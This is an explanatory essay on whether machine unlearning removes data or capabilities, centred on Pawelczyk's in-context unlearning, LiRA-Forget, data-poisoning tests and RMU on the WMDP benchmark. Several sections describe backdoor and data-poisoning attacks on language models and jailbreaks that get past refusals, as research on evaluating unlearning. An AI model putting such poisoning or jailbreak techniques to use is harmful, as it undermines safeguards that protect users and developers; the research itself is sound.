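# Martin Pawelczyk on whether machine unlearning can reliably remove data or capabilities

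## What unlearning means, and Pawelczyk's first method for it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developers had never used certain training data. A developer might want to remove an example because the person it describes has asked for erasure or a copyright owner has demanded a takedown. But there is no single record to delete, because training adjusts a neural network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, and each example shifts a great many of them very slightly. Training a new model without the example would remove its influence, but for a large language model that means paying for the training a second time, so researchers look for cheaper updates.

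Martin Pawelczyk studies whether those lower-compute updates work. He has been assistant professor for Responsible AI at the University of Vienna since February 2026. Before that, he completed a doctorate at Tübingen and was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard under Himabindu Lakkaraju and Seth Neel, who co-wrote the paper on his first unlearning method.

Pawelczyk's position is that nobody should trust an approximate unlearning method without strong tests or a proof behind it, but that better methods are still worth building. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) found that eight methods failed to undo deliberate tampering with training data. They judged such methods not yet "ready for prime time" and asked for proper evaluations or provable guarantees. There is some support for the second part of his position on his web page,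 where he lists how to build unlearning frameworks that better balance privacy and utility among the questions he works on. Treating both parts as his settled view is an inference, though a fairly safe one because he is a joint first author of the paper. He and his co-authors had also published an approximate method of their own and made a confident claim about it.

### What counts as success

Exact unlearning is retraining without the data, or any procedure that guarantees the same result. Some exact methods organise training in advance so that deleting data requires rerunning only part of the training. Approximate unlearning updates the finished model, which takes less compute than retraining. The result should be close to a retrained model, but there is usually no proof that it is. In both cases the developer divides the training data into a forget set, the examples to remove, and a retain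 set, the examples to keep.

Gradient ascent is a simple approximate method. Ordinary training takes many small steps to lower the model's loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. Gradient ascent instead takes steps that raise the loss on the forget set.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that researchers often treat retraining as the gold standard. By that standard, an approximate method succeeds if nobody can tell the unlearned model from one retrained without the forget set. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, therefore follow earlier work and compare distributions of models. If $S$ is the training data and $S_f$ is the forget set, retraining without the forget set produces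 models with distribution $p_{S \setminus S_f}$, and training on everything and then unlearning produces models with distribution $p_U$. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the distance $d(p_{S \setminus S_f}, p_U)$ is small.

That definition does not require the model to do badly on the forget set, so a rise in loss there does not show that unlearning worked. The 2025 paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrates this with cases from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. If the forget set is an entire class, a model retrained without it will fail on every picture of that class, so a high loss is correct. If the forget set is a handful of ordinary pictures chosen at random, the retrained model will still recognise most of them because it has learned from thousands of similar ones, so a high loss is a sign that unlearning went wrong. If the forget set consists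 of pictures that the original model already misclassified, nobody can predict how the retrained model would classify them. A model may also do badly on the forget set for unrelated reasons while it still holds information about those examples. The right loss is the one the retrained model would have, and measuring it directly requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

### Membership inference and LiRA-Forget

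Researchers get around this with a tool from privacy research called a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to predict whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to have lower loss on examples they were trained on, so the simplest version flags any example whose loss falls below a threshold $\tau$.

Such a test can flag examples wrongly or miss them, and it is usually scored by its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. For example, it might be run on 1,000 examples from the training data and 1,000 from outside it, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flags 10 of the outside examples. If it also flags about 10 of the training examples, it does no better than chance. If it flags 25, there is a leak. Privacy researchers prefer this score to an average over all thresholds because an attacker who can identify even a few people with great confidence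 has already done harm, which an average can hide. Under exact unlearning, the true positive rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold.

A single threshold for all examples is crude, though, because any competent model has a low loss on easy examples whether or not it trained on them. Shadow models address this problem. Some are trained with a given example and some without it, to show how its presence changes a model's behaviour. The likelihood-ratio attack LiRA, the strongest membership test when Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju were writing, works this way. They adapted it to unlearning under the name LiRA-Forget, and another group proposed a similar test at about the same time.

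LiRA-Forget treats the evaluation as a choice between two hypotheses about a model $f$:

- $H_0$: $f$ comes from retraining without the forget set.
- $H_1$: $f$ comes from training on everything and then unlearning the forget set.

A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, establishes that at any fixed false positive rate no test beats a threshold on the likelihood ratio, meaning how probable the evidence is under $H_1$ divided by how probable it is under $H_0$. Nobody can compute that ratio for a whole language model with its hundreds of millions of weights. So Pawelczyk and colleagues reduce each model to its losses $\ell$ on the forget examples and take the ratio of those:

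$$\hat{\Lambda} = \prod_{(x,y) \in S_f} \frac{p_U(\ell(f(x),y))}{p_{S \setminus S_f}(\ell(f(x),y))}$$

The two distributions in the fraction still need estimating, which they do in four steps.

1. Draw ten random subsets of the data, arranged so that each forget set appears in five of them, and fine-tune one shadow model on each subset.
2. Run the unlearning method on the five models that trained on the forget set, and record how confident each then is in the right answers there. (The score sets the model's confidence in the correct label against its confidence in everything else it could have output.)
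3. Record the same score for the five models that never trained on the forget set. These stand in for retrained models.
4. Fit a bell curve to each group of scores, and use the two curves to compute the ratio for any model under test.

Unlearning passes when the test fails. The ideal result is a true positive rate of 0.01 at a false positive rate of 0.01.

This is a much better measure than raw loss because it penalises a model for doing too badly on the forget set as well as too well. But it tests only the forget examples, so it misses any effect they had on how the model treats other inputs. It also uses only five models per curve. According to the 2025 paper, an accurate evaluation of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of shadow models, and an underpowered test makes an unlearning method look more effective than it is. Still, ten shadow models were enough to detect a leak of more than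 twice the chance level in models that had undergone no unlearning, so the results are informative.

### In-context unlearning

Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju applied this test to in-context unlearning, a method for operators who cannot readily update a model's weights. Many organisations can query a language model but not modify it, and even those that hold the weights may lack the hardware to update them for every deletion request. The method relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. To imitate a deletion, the operator puts the forget examples into the prompt with changed labels.

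The paper illustrates this with a model fine-tuned to score people from short records. Suppose Alice asks for the deletion of her record. From then on, the prompt for a query about Eve looks like this:

| Record in the prompt | Score in the training data | Score in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, net worth 30K, zip code 1010 | Positive | Neutral |
| Bob, net worth 6K, zip code 1012 | Neutral | Neutral |
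| Eve, net worth −10K, zip code 0001 | Negative | left blank for the model to fill in |

The prompt starts with Alice's record and a randomly chosen wrong score, followed by some correctly scored records (one here, two to six in the main experiments) and then the query. The model outputs the most probable next word. Fine-tuning had made the model more confident about Alice's score than it would otherwise have been, and the wrong score in the prompt lowers that confidence. On its own, the wrong score lowers it too much, and the correct records reduce this effect.

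So the method depends on how many correct records the prompt contains. Four or six worked best in the paper's tests. With only two, the result was worse than no unlearning. The area under the curve, a summary of the test's success on which 0.5 is guessing, was 0.67, against 0.58 for the untouched model. The effect also depends on changing the label of the example that the operator wants to remove. Leaving that label unchanged did not give the same benefit, and neither did changing the label of a random other example, at least at low false positive rates.

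The main experiments used Bloom, an open family of language models, mostly in the 1.1-billion-parameter size, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The team fine-tuned the models on 25,000 examples at a time, drawn from datasets of film reviews, Amazon reviews, news articles and question-answer pairs, and then unlearned 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples. Because all the deletions were of fine-tuning data, the experiments give no evidence about unlearning text from pretraining, the far larger first stage of training, in which a language model acquires most of its knowledge.

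The team found only one earlier method for language models to compare with, gradient ascent. In-context unlearning had a lower true positive rate than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons, and its rates stayed close to chance across the classification datasets. Llama-2 gave similar results to Bloom. On film reviews, the reduction in leakage grew with model size, from about 42% at 560 million parameters to 54% at 7.1 billion, though that trend is based on four models of one family.

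Gradient ascent was a weak baseline at 5 and 10 deletions, where it did worse than leaving the model alone. Figures from the first version of the paper suggest why. On film reviews with the 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom, Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023) report that after gradient ascent the model classified 86.0% of the forget examples correctly, against 91.9% of fresh test examples. A retrained model should do about equally well on both, so gradient ascent had overshot, making the forget examples stand out as too hard for the model. In-context unlearning came closer to equal accuracy, with 90.3% on forget examples and 88.1% on test examples, but it lowered general accuracy, since the untouched model scored 92.0% on the test examples. The accuracy ranking changed at 20 deletions, where gradient ascent's accuracy fell sharply while that of in-context unlearning held roughly steady.

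Question answering was harder. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages, the true positive rate fell from 0.0247 to 0.0140 with 10 deletions. The paper reports this as a 43% reduction in leakage. A perfect method would lower the rate to the chance level of 0.01, and measured against that level, about 73% of the detectable leak disappeared. But accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%, a large drop for deleting ten examples out of 25,000, possibly because the prompt contained ten wrong answers. With 5 deletions, accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 68.7%, but most of the leak remained, with the true positive rate falling from 0.0241 to 0.0183.

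### What stays behind

Because LiRA-Forget could not reliably tell unlearned examples from ones the model had never trained on, Pawelczyk and his co-authors concluded that their method "reliably removes the influence of training points on the model". That reasoning equates influence with what one test can detect, and on SQuAD the test could still detect some difference. In-context unlearning also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who queries the model without the special prompt, or who obtains a copy of the weights, has the original model with Alice's influence intact.

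A later survey, *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim to suppress it, which stop a model from showing knowledge that may remain in its weights. It classifies in-context unlearning as suppression, because true removal has to change the parameters. In another survey, Liu and colleagues argue that methods working through the input may not produce truly unlearned models, and they warn of a false sense of security, since the right adversarial prompt may get around these methods.

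The method can be defended on the grounds that successful unlearning is defined by behaviour. If the "model" is the whole service, weights and prompt together, and outsiders can reach it only through that service, then it meets the definition when its behaviour is indistinguishable from a retrained model's. This seems right, but it makes the guarantee depend on who controls access and how good the test is.

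*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), which proposes a rival prompt-based method, argues less convincingly that in-context unlearning is not true forgetting because it teaches the model to give wrong outputs. The method uses wrong labels only to match the confidence of a retrained model, and in the film-review experiment the model still got nine in ten forget examples right. The paper's stronger objection is that sorting texts into categories reveals little about whether a model has lost knowledge. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, adds that the method depends on how well a given model learns from its prompt, and that it had results only for classification, where there are labels to flip. Pawelczyk and his co-authors partly answered this last point by later adding the SQuAD experiment, but they leave open whether the method can work for open-ended writing.

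In-context unlearning requires the operator to keep the data, which is a problem for anyone who wants it deleted in the ordinary sense. Alice's record must stay in storage so that it can go into the prompt whenever the model runs. Before her request, the record had left a faint statistical trace in the weights; afterwards the service handles it verbatim. Pawelczyk and his colleagues point out that other researchers had shown outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a prompt from a model's outputs, and they left for future work the question of whether in-context unlearning is vulnerable to such theft.

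Much of the method's appeal was that on Llama-2 it needed only about 30 to 34 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly half of what gradient ascent took. But each deletion lengthens the prompt, which slows queries down. A query took 0.42 seconds with one deletion and 1.64 seconds with twenty, compared with 0.40 seconds after gradient ascent. Pawelczyk and his co-authors say that the current design cannot handle larger deletion requests. They offer the method as a way to "patch" a model until its owner can update it or deploy a retrained version, and that description fits the evidence better than "reliably removes" does. The evidence dates from 2024 and comes from models with at most 7.1 billion parameters.

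Prompts can also make exact unlearning possible if the developer plans for deletion from the start. In *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2025) adapt a model to its task by putting examples in the prompt instead of updating its weights. The task data never enter the weights, so the weights do not have to be changed to remove the data. This does not help when the weights have already absorbed the data, which is the problem Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju set out to solve.

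Pawelczyk already doubted approximate unlearning when he presented in-context unlearning at a conference in July 2024. A month earlier, the poisoning study had earned a spotlight talk at a workshop. In that study, he and his colleagues state that passing a membership test does not guarantee that all traces of the data are gone. They did not examine in-context unlearning, because all eight methods in the study change the model's weights.

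## Poisoning tests: the case that approximate unlearning leaves data behind

Data poisoning means altering some training examples to change the trained model in a chosen way. It is useful for testing unlearning because the tester knows what effect the altered examples had, and so which effect should disappear when they are unlearned. If the model still shows that effect after unlearning, the unlearning has failed, because a model retrained without them would not show it.

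Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight approximate methods this way. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative. They usually poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training examples. The conditions favoured the methods, since each received the complete set of poisons as its forget set, whereas a developer who discovers tampering may find only part of it. Each could also use up to 10% of the compute of the original training. The eight did not include RMU, a method for removing hazardous knowledge.

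The poisons were of four kinds:

- Indiscriminate poisons lower a classifier's accuracy on everything.
- Targeted poisons make a classifier mislabel one chosen picture and leave the rest alone.
- Backdoor poisons make a language model give the attacker's answer whenever a review contains a certain word.
- Gaussian poisons are random noise added to training examples. They hardly affect accuracy, and the tester uses them as a tracer.

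### The Gaussian test

The tester takes a clean training example $x$ with label $y$, adds random noise $\xi$ drawn from $N(0, \varepsilon^2 I_d)$, and keeps a copy of the noise. The model trains on $x + \xi$. After unlearning, the tester computes the gradient $g = \nabla_x \ell(\theta, (x, y))$ at the clean example, which is the direction in which changing the input raises the model's loss fastest. The test statistic measures how well that direction lines up with the stored noise:

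$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert}$$

If no trace of the noise remains, $g$ does not depend on $\xi$, and $\langle g, \xi \rangle$ is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, with mean 0 and variance $\varepsilon^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$. Dividing it by $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$ therefore gives exactly $N(0,1)$, for any model and training method.

If a trace does remain, the mean moves away from zero. Training lowered the loss at $x + \xi$, so the loss tends to fall in the direction of the noise. (This makes the raw alignment negative; the study quotes its size, $\mu$.) In practice the values follow $N(\mu, 1)$ closely. A test that wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of unused noise then has a true positive rate of

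$$\mathrm{TPR} = 1 - \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

If $\mu = 0.3$, for example, then at a 1% false positive rate the threshold is 2.33 and the true positive rate is $1 - \Phi(2.03)$, or about 2.1%. For any single example, that is barely better than guessing. But the average of 750 such values has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{750}$, about 0.037, so a mean of 0.3 lies about 8 standard errors from zero, which would practically never happen by chance.

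With 750 noisy pictures in the training data of a ResNet-18, $\mu$ was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after noisy gradient descent, one of the eight methods. Noise that the model had never trained on gave 0.013. So the method removed about a third of the shift, and what remained was still more than 6 standard errors from zero.

A trace this small poses little risk to any one person. The tester also has the exact noise and can compute gradients inside the model, which an outsider usually cannot, and detecting the noise does not mean the picture can be reconstructed. However, the trace refutes the claim that the model behaves as if it had never used the data. A small $\mu$ also does not limit the leak, since another attack might extract more from the same weights.

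The Gaussian test takes little compute. It needs one training run and then about half a minute for ResNet-18, whereas LiRA-Forget needs many shadow models. The Gaussian test's main drawback is that the tester has to add the noise before training, so it can't audit a finished model whose developers didn't add noise to their data.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the Gaussian poisoning test with the standard loss-threshold membership test. Most of the eight methods passed the standard test, and all failed the Gaussian one on ResNet-18. Passing the standard test meant little, because at low false positive rates it detected almost nothing even before unlearning. This is good evidence against relying on the standard test, but not against LiRA-Forget, which the study did not run on these models.

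### What the eight methods removed

The table gives Pawelczyk and colleagues' ResNet-18 results for Gaussian and indiscriminate poisons, with 1.5% of the training data poisoned. A perfect unlearning method would match the retraining row.

| Method | What it does | Noisy pictures flagged at 1% false positives | Accuracy after indiscriminate poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 2.8% | 81.67% |
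| Retraining | Trains again without the poisons | 1.0% (ideal) | 89.24% |
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the retain set | 2.8% | 87.71% |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise in each step | 1.5% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set | 1.8% | 10% |
| NegGrad+ | Combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set | 2.4% | 10% |
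| CFk | Continues training only the last few layers | 2.7% | 71.20% |
| EUk | Resets the last few layers and retrains them | 2.6% | 49.90% |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to agree with the original on the retain set and differ on the forget set | Above 1% | 85.48% |
| SSD | Shrinks weights that matter mostly to the forget set | Above 1% | Not reported |

Gradient descent recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisons but left the noise as detectable as before. Noisy gradient descent had the best score on the noise, but in the other experiment it left the ten-class classifier no more accurate than random guessing. Gradient ascent also removed much of the noise signal, but only by damaging the model, whose accuracy fell to 62.1%, against 89.9% for retraining. A developer who ran only one of these experiments could easily choose the wrong method.

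The paper's own figures show that SCRUB partly worked against indiscriminate poisons, although the text says it "completely fails" against both these and targeted poisons. SCRUB raised accuracy from 81.67% to 85.48%, and from 69.62% to 84.15% under the heaviest attack, in which 2.5% of the data was poisoned. It still fell short of retraining.

No method removed the targeted or backdoor poisons from both kinds of model. The targeted attack worked on only about 30% of the pictures chosen as targets, so the targeted result is based on fewer cases than it might seem. The indiscriminate attack placed no limit on how much the poisons could differ from normal pictures, and Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that the attack may not be realistic.

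For language models, the Gaussian evidence is thin. With 1.5% of the reviews poisoned, the test flagged 11.9% of the poisoned reviews at a 10% false positive rate before any unlearning, so there was hardly a signal to remove. With 2.5% poisoned, it flagged 14.3%. Noisy gradient descent reduced this to 11.0%, but accuracy fell to 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining. The backdoor is better evidence for language models because it had a visible effect that the methods failed to undo, though two of the eight methods, SCRUB and SSD, were not tested in that experiment.

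Using *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning, other researchers also found that success at removing flipped labels and backdoors from image classifiers varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. SSD had done well in earlier studies of poison removal, and Pawelczyk and colleagues attributed its worse results in their tests to their attacks being more adversarial.

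The team made a narrower claim than the paper's title when it presented the work in July 2024 at GenLaw, a workshop on generative AI and law. According to the live summary by Grimmelmann (2024), in *GenLaw 2024*, the speaker said the methods they tried "weren't really successful" at removing Gaussian poison and none did well on both vision and language tasks. Grimmelmann does not record which author spoke. The programme, ICML's *Spotlight Paper Presentations* (2024), has an unexplained asterisk beside Pawelczyk's name, but that is not enough to attribute the words to him alone. Pawelczyk also lists a Huawei keynote from January 2026, but the listing does not show what he argued there.

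### Two proposed causes

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that poisons move the model further than ordinary examples do, so undoing them takes more steps than limited compute allows. To test this, they trained a logistic regression classifier on ResNet-18 features, with and without 384 poisons, and measured how far the weights moved. Removing targeted or indiscriminate poisons moved the weights much further than removing 384 random clean pictures.

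The second explanation is that gradient descent on the retain set can move the weights only in directions that affect the loss on that data. If the poisons pushed the model in a direction orthogonal to all of those, further training on clean data will not push it back. The team checked this on artificial data with linear regression, where they could compute the required correction exactly. The updates from clean data were nearly orthogonal to that correction.

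Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes from simple models with a single best solution, which deep networks do not have. Neither experiment used Gaussian poisons. The first explanation also fits Gaussian poisons poorly, since they barely affect the model's behaviour, yet most of the methods hardly reduced their trace.

If these explanations are right, and poisons are unusually hard to remove because attackers design them to have a large effect, then failing to remove them is little evidence that unlearning would also fail on an ordinary record like Alice's, which was not designed to affect the model. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, but it considers poisoning tests particularly informative because they check whether an influence on behaviour has gone, not just whether the model avoids certain outputs. That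 is a good reason to run the tests, but it does not show that their results apply to ordinary deletion requests.

### Ordinary examples

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) give a better answer in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, where they found that ordinary examples stay detectable too. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran unlearning 40 times on each, removing 200 random pictures of one class every time. They then compared a membership test that applies the same rule to every picture with U-LiRA, which uses a separate rule for each picture. U-LiRA works like LiRA-Forget but uses 128 shadow models per curve.

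Before unlearning, both tests could distinguish pictures the model was trained on from new ones with over 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After unlearning with either of the two best methods, one of which was SCRUB, the weaker test's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the weaker test's. The methods did reduce how much the model leaked about its training data, but the weaker test made the reduction look much larger than it was.

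Hayes and colleagues trace the problem to models forgetting different examples at different speeds. A method that stops when the forget set looks right on average will have unlearned some examples too much and others too little, and testing each example separately detects both errors. Unlearning can also weaken privacy for people who never asked for deletion. After NegGrad+, nearly 70% of the retained pictures in the class were easier to identify as training data than before.

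The results were worse for a language model. The team fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on about 1,300 examples, including 100 invented pieces of private information and 100 false answers, then tried to make it unlearn those two sets with gradient ascent or gradient descent. With gradient descent, U-LiRA's accuracy on both sets never fell below 80%.

These experiments probably overstate the leak from a typical deployed system. The language model was trained on the small dataset 15 times and could reproduce the planted examples, and the image classifiers reached only 73% accuracy, partly because they were trained on half the data. But Hayes and colleagues do answer the objection that the failures might be peculiar to poisons, by showing that they are not. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) also found, using entirely clean data, that an unlearned model recognised slightly altered versions of the forgotten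 examples more often than a retrained model did.

### Datamodel matching

Seth Neel, who supervised the poisoning study jointly with two others, also co-authored a more hopeful paper, *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024). The paper addresses the problem that gradient ascent has no target loss at which to stop. Its method first predicts the retrained model's outputs, then fine-tunes the existing model to match them.

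The predictions come from datamodels, simple formulas that estimate how a model's output on an input $x$ depends on which examples were in its training data. Each training example $i$ gets a weight $\beta_i(x)$ for its effect on that output. To predict the output after deletion, the developer subtracts the weights of the forget set $S_F$ from the current model's output $f_x(\theta)$:

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in S_F} \beta_i(x)$$

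The developer then fine-tunes the model until its outputs match $h(x)$ on the forget set and on a small sample of the retain set. On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the results came close to those of full retraining. When the team used real outputs from retrained models as targets, the fine-tuning step took less than 5% of the compute needed for retraining.

That figure leaves out the compute needed to estimate the datamodels. Estimating them took between a thousand and forty thousand training runs in the paper's experiments, so the method saves compute only if the developer can reuse them for a great many deletions. An estimator called TRAK needed a thousandth of the compute and still beat the earlier methods, though it did worse than the full datamodels. Georgiev and colleagues say that even the most efficient estimators need at least about as much compute as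 training the original model. Their method also does not yet extend to language models or to long series of requests, and their main experiments do not include poisons, so it has not passed the tests that the other eight methods failed.

Georgiev and colleagues also removed five points from a linear regression with 100 ordinary data points and 400 dimensions, and found that less than 0.01% of the required correction lay in directions covered by the retained data. Evidently, an orthogonal shift doesn't require poisons. This makes orthogonality, the second proposed cause, less convincing as an explanation of what is special about poisons, but it strengthens the case that training on the retain set alone is a poor way to unlearn anything. It also suggests that a better method needs to use the forget examples themselves and have a target for each.

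Researchers have since proposed methods specifically for bad data. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025), for example, aims for a universal method for corrupted data. The poisoning study covers eight methods available in 2024, so its results may not apply to later ones.

### Traces and forgetting in pretraining

Pawelczyk has since used the Gaussian test on pretraining, which neither of his unlearning papers covered. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open language model, from scratch on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran ten experiments in that one run. In one experiment, they added Gaussian noise to the model's internal representation of some of the text. The noise remained detectable above chance at a 1% false positive rate, most clearly when added late in training. The standard loss-based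 test found no signal in unmarked text that appeared only once, which is consistent with its poor performance in the poisoning study.

Another experiment planted the answers to benchmark questions in the training data. The model's score rose by only about one percentage point on questions that appeared four times, but by 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times. Bordt and Pawelczyk conclude that the model had almost completely forgotten the light contamination. Continued training can evidently remove most of a small effect on behaviour without any unlearning method, but a sensitive test can still find statistical traces of data that appeared once in training. The two experiments used different data, so they do not show that both happen to the same example.

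Bordt and Pawelczyk also added 152 million tokens of news articles from MUSE-News, an unlearning benchmark, to the run. They used nine conditions, which varied how often an article appeared (1, 10 or 100 times) and whether they split it into paragraphs. They did not try to unlearn the articles, and they report no results for this experiment. They included the articles to give later researchers a model whose exposure to each one is known.

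## The optimistic case: removing hazardous knowledge with RMU

A developer who wants a model that can't help anyone build a weapon has no particular reason to care whether the weights still carry a faint trace of one virology paper, as long as users can't get dangerous help. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning can prevent a model from giving such help.

Developers mostly rely on training a model to refuse harmful requests. But the knowledge stays in the model, and attackers keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past the refusals. If unlearning has removed the knowledge, a successful jailbreak yields nothing useful. Li and colleagues make this case mainly for companies that keep their weights private and let users reach the model through an interface. They see unlearning as one safeguard among several, and suggest that companies give approved users,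 such as security professionals and virologists, access to the original model.

### The WMDP benchmark

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

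A public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so the questions instead cover knowledge that is a precursor to, neighbour of or component of the dangerous kind. The hope is that removing this proxy knowledge will also remove the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. One model's accuracy on those was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable support for using the proxy, but it covers only one model and one subject.

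A high score doesn't mean a model is dangerous, because building a weapon takes reasoning as well as facts. The biology questions are also partly guessable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that had never learned the subject might therefore score well above 25%.

### How RMU works

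RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer reads. RMU fine-tunes the model with a two-part loss on the activations $M(t)$ at one chosen layer. The forget loss applies to hazardous texts $x_f$, each $L_f$ tokens long:

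$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a direction that RMU picks at random once and then keeps fixed, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. The retain loss applies to ordinary texts $x_r$ and keeps their activations close to those of the original model:

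$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly RMU preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. An earlier version steered the activations in a direction meant to represent a novice, but Li and colleagues found that the method worked because of the size of the activations, not their direction. Later layers process activations that large poorly.

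The hazardous texts were biology papers and passages about offensive cybersecurity, and the ordinary texts came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The table gives their 2024 results, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to measure general knowledge.

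| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 63.7% → 43.8% | 44.0% → 39.3% | 58.1% → 51.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 63.7% → 50.2% | 44.0% → 35.0% | 58.1% → 40.7% |

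SCRUB and SSD, which had also failed the poisoning tests, removed less hazardous knowledge than RMU and did more damage to the model. SCRUB may have done badly because it needs most of the relevant training examples, which a developer trying to remove a whole subject rarely has.

RMU lowers overall MMLU accuracy only slightly, but accuracy drops sharply in subjects close to the hazardous knowledge. Yi-34B's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 22.3% on virology questions and from 84.0% to 46.0% on computer security. It fell less on college biology, from 88.9% to 84.0%. A medical student would therefore lose much of the model's help with viruses.

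Li and colleagues also tried to get the knowledge back without changing the weights. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the model's activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but failed on the unlearned model after 2,500. This result is encouraging, but they ran the search on only two prompts.

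Newer methods have improved on RMU's scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU and slightly higher MMLU accuracy on two small models. In *Beyond forgetting* (2026), Dang, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the random target direction with one that represents a concept. Steering Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous text towards truthfulness lowered its combined WMDP score from 54.4% to 28.2% and raised its accuracy on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Steering towards positive sentiment instead reduced the share of negative film-review sentences that the model classified as negative from 82.5% to 43.9%. Whoever picks the direction can therefore change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, and neither WMDP nor MMLU would reveal the change.

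### Removing data and removing a capability

Pawelczyk does not seem to have commented on WMDP or RMU. The poisoning paper mentions harmful knowledge only as one use of model editing, so any comparison between his work and RMU is an inference. Li and colleagues list his in-context unlearning among methods that erase specific samples or facts rather than entire domains.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between unlearning for privacy, which removes a particular part of the training data, and unlearning for content regulation, which removes whatever knowledge lets a model produce forbidden content, whichever documents it came from. Pawelczyk's tests measure whether known examples still influence the model, while WMDP measures whether a capability has gone, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

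Suppose a developer deletes one virology paper from the training data and retrains the model from scratch. This is exact unlearning, so the new model passes any valid test of that paper's influence. But its WMDP score would hardly change, because textbooks and other papers teach most of the same material.

Yi-34B after RMU shows the reverse. It scores close to chance on WMDP, but in the jailbreak tests it answered hazardous questions with gibberish. A model retrained without the hazardous papers would still write fluent sentences about viruses, even if they were wrong. LiRA-Forget penalises a model for doing too badly on the forget set, so it should easily distinguish the two models. RMU's biology scores of 31% to 34% are also lower than the 46% that always choosing the longest answer would score, which suggests disrupted processing more than missing knowledge.

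If RMU removed the capability, it would not matter for safety that a sensitive test could still detect the documents. So Pawelczyk's results don't refute Li and colleagues, but they do give a reason for caution, because they show that a method can pass a standard test and fail a more sensitive one.

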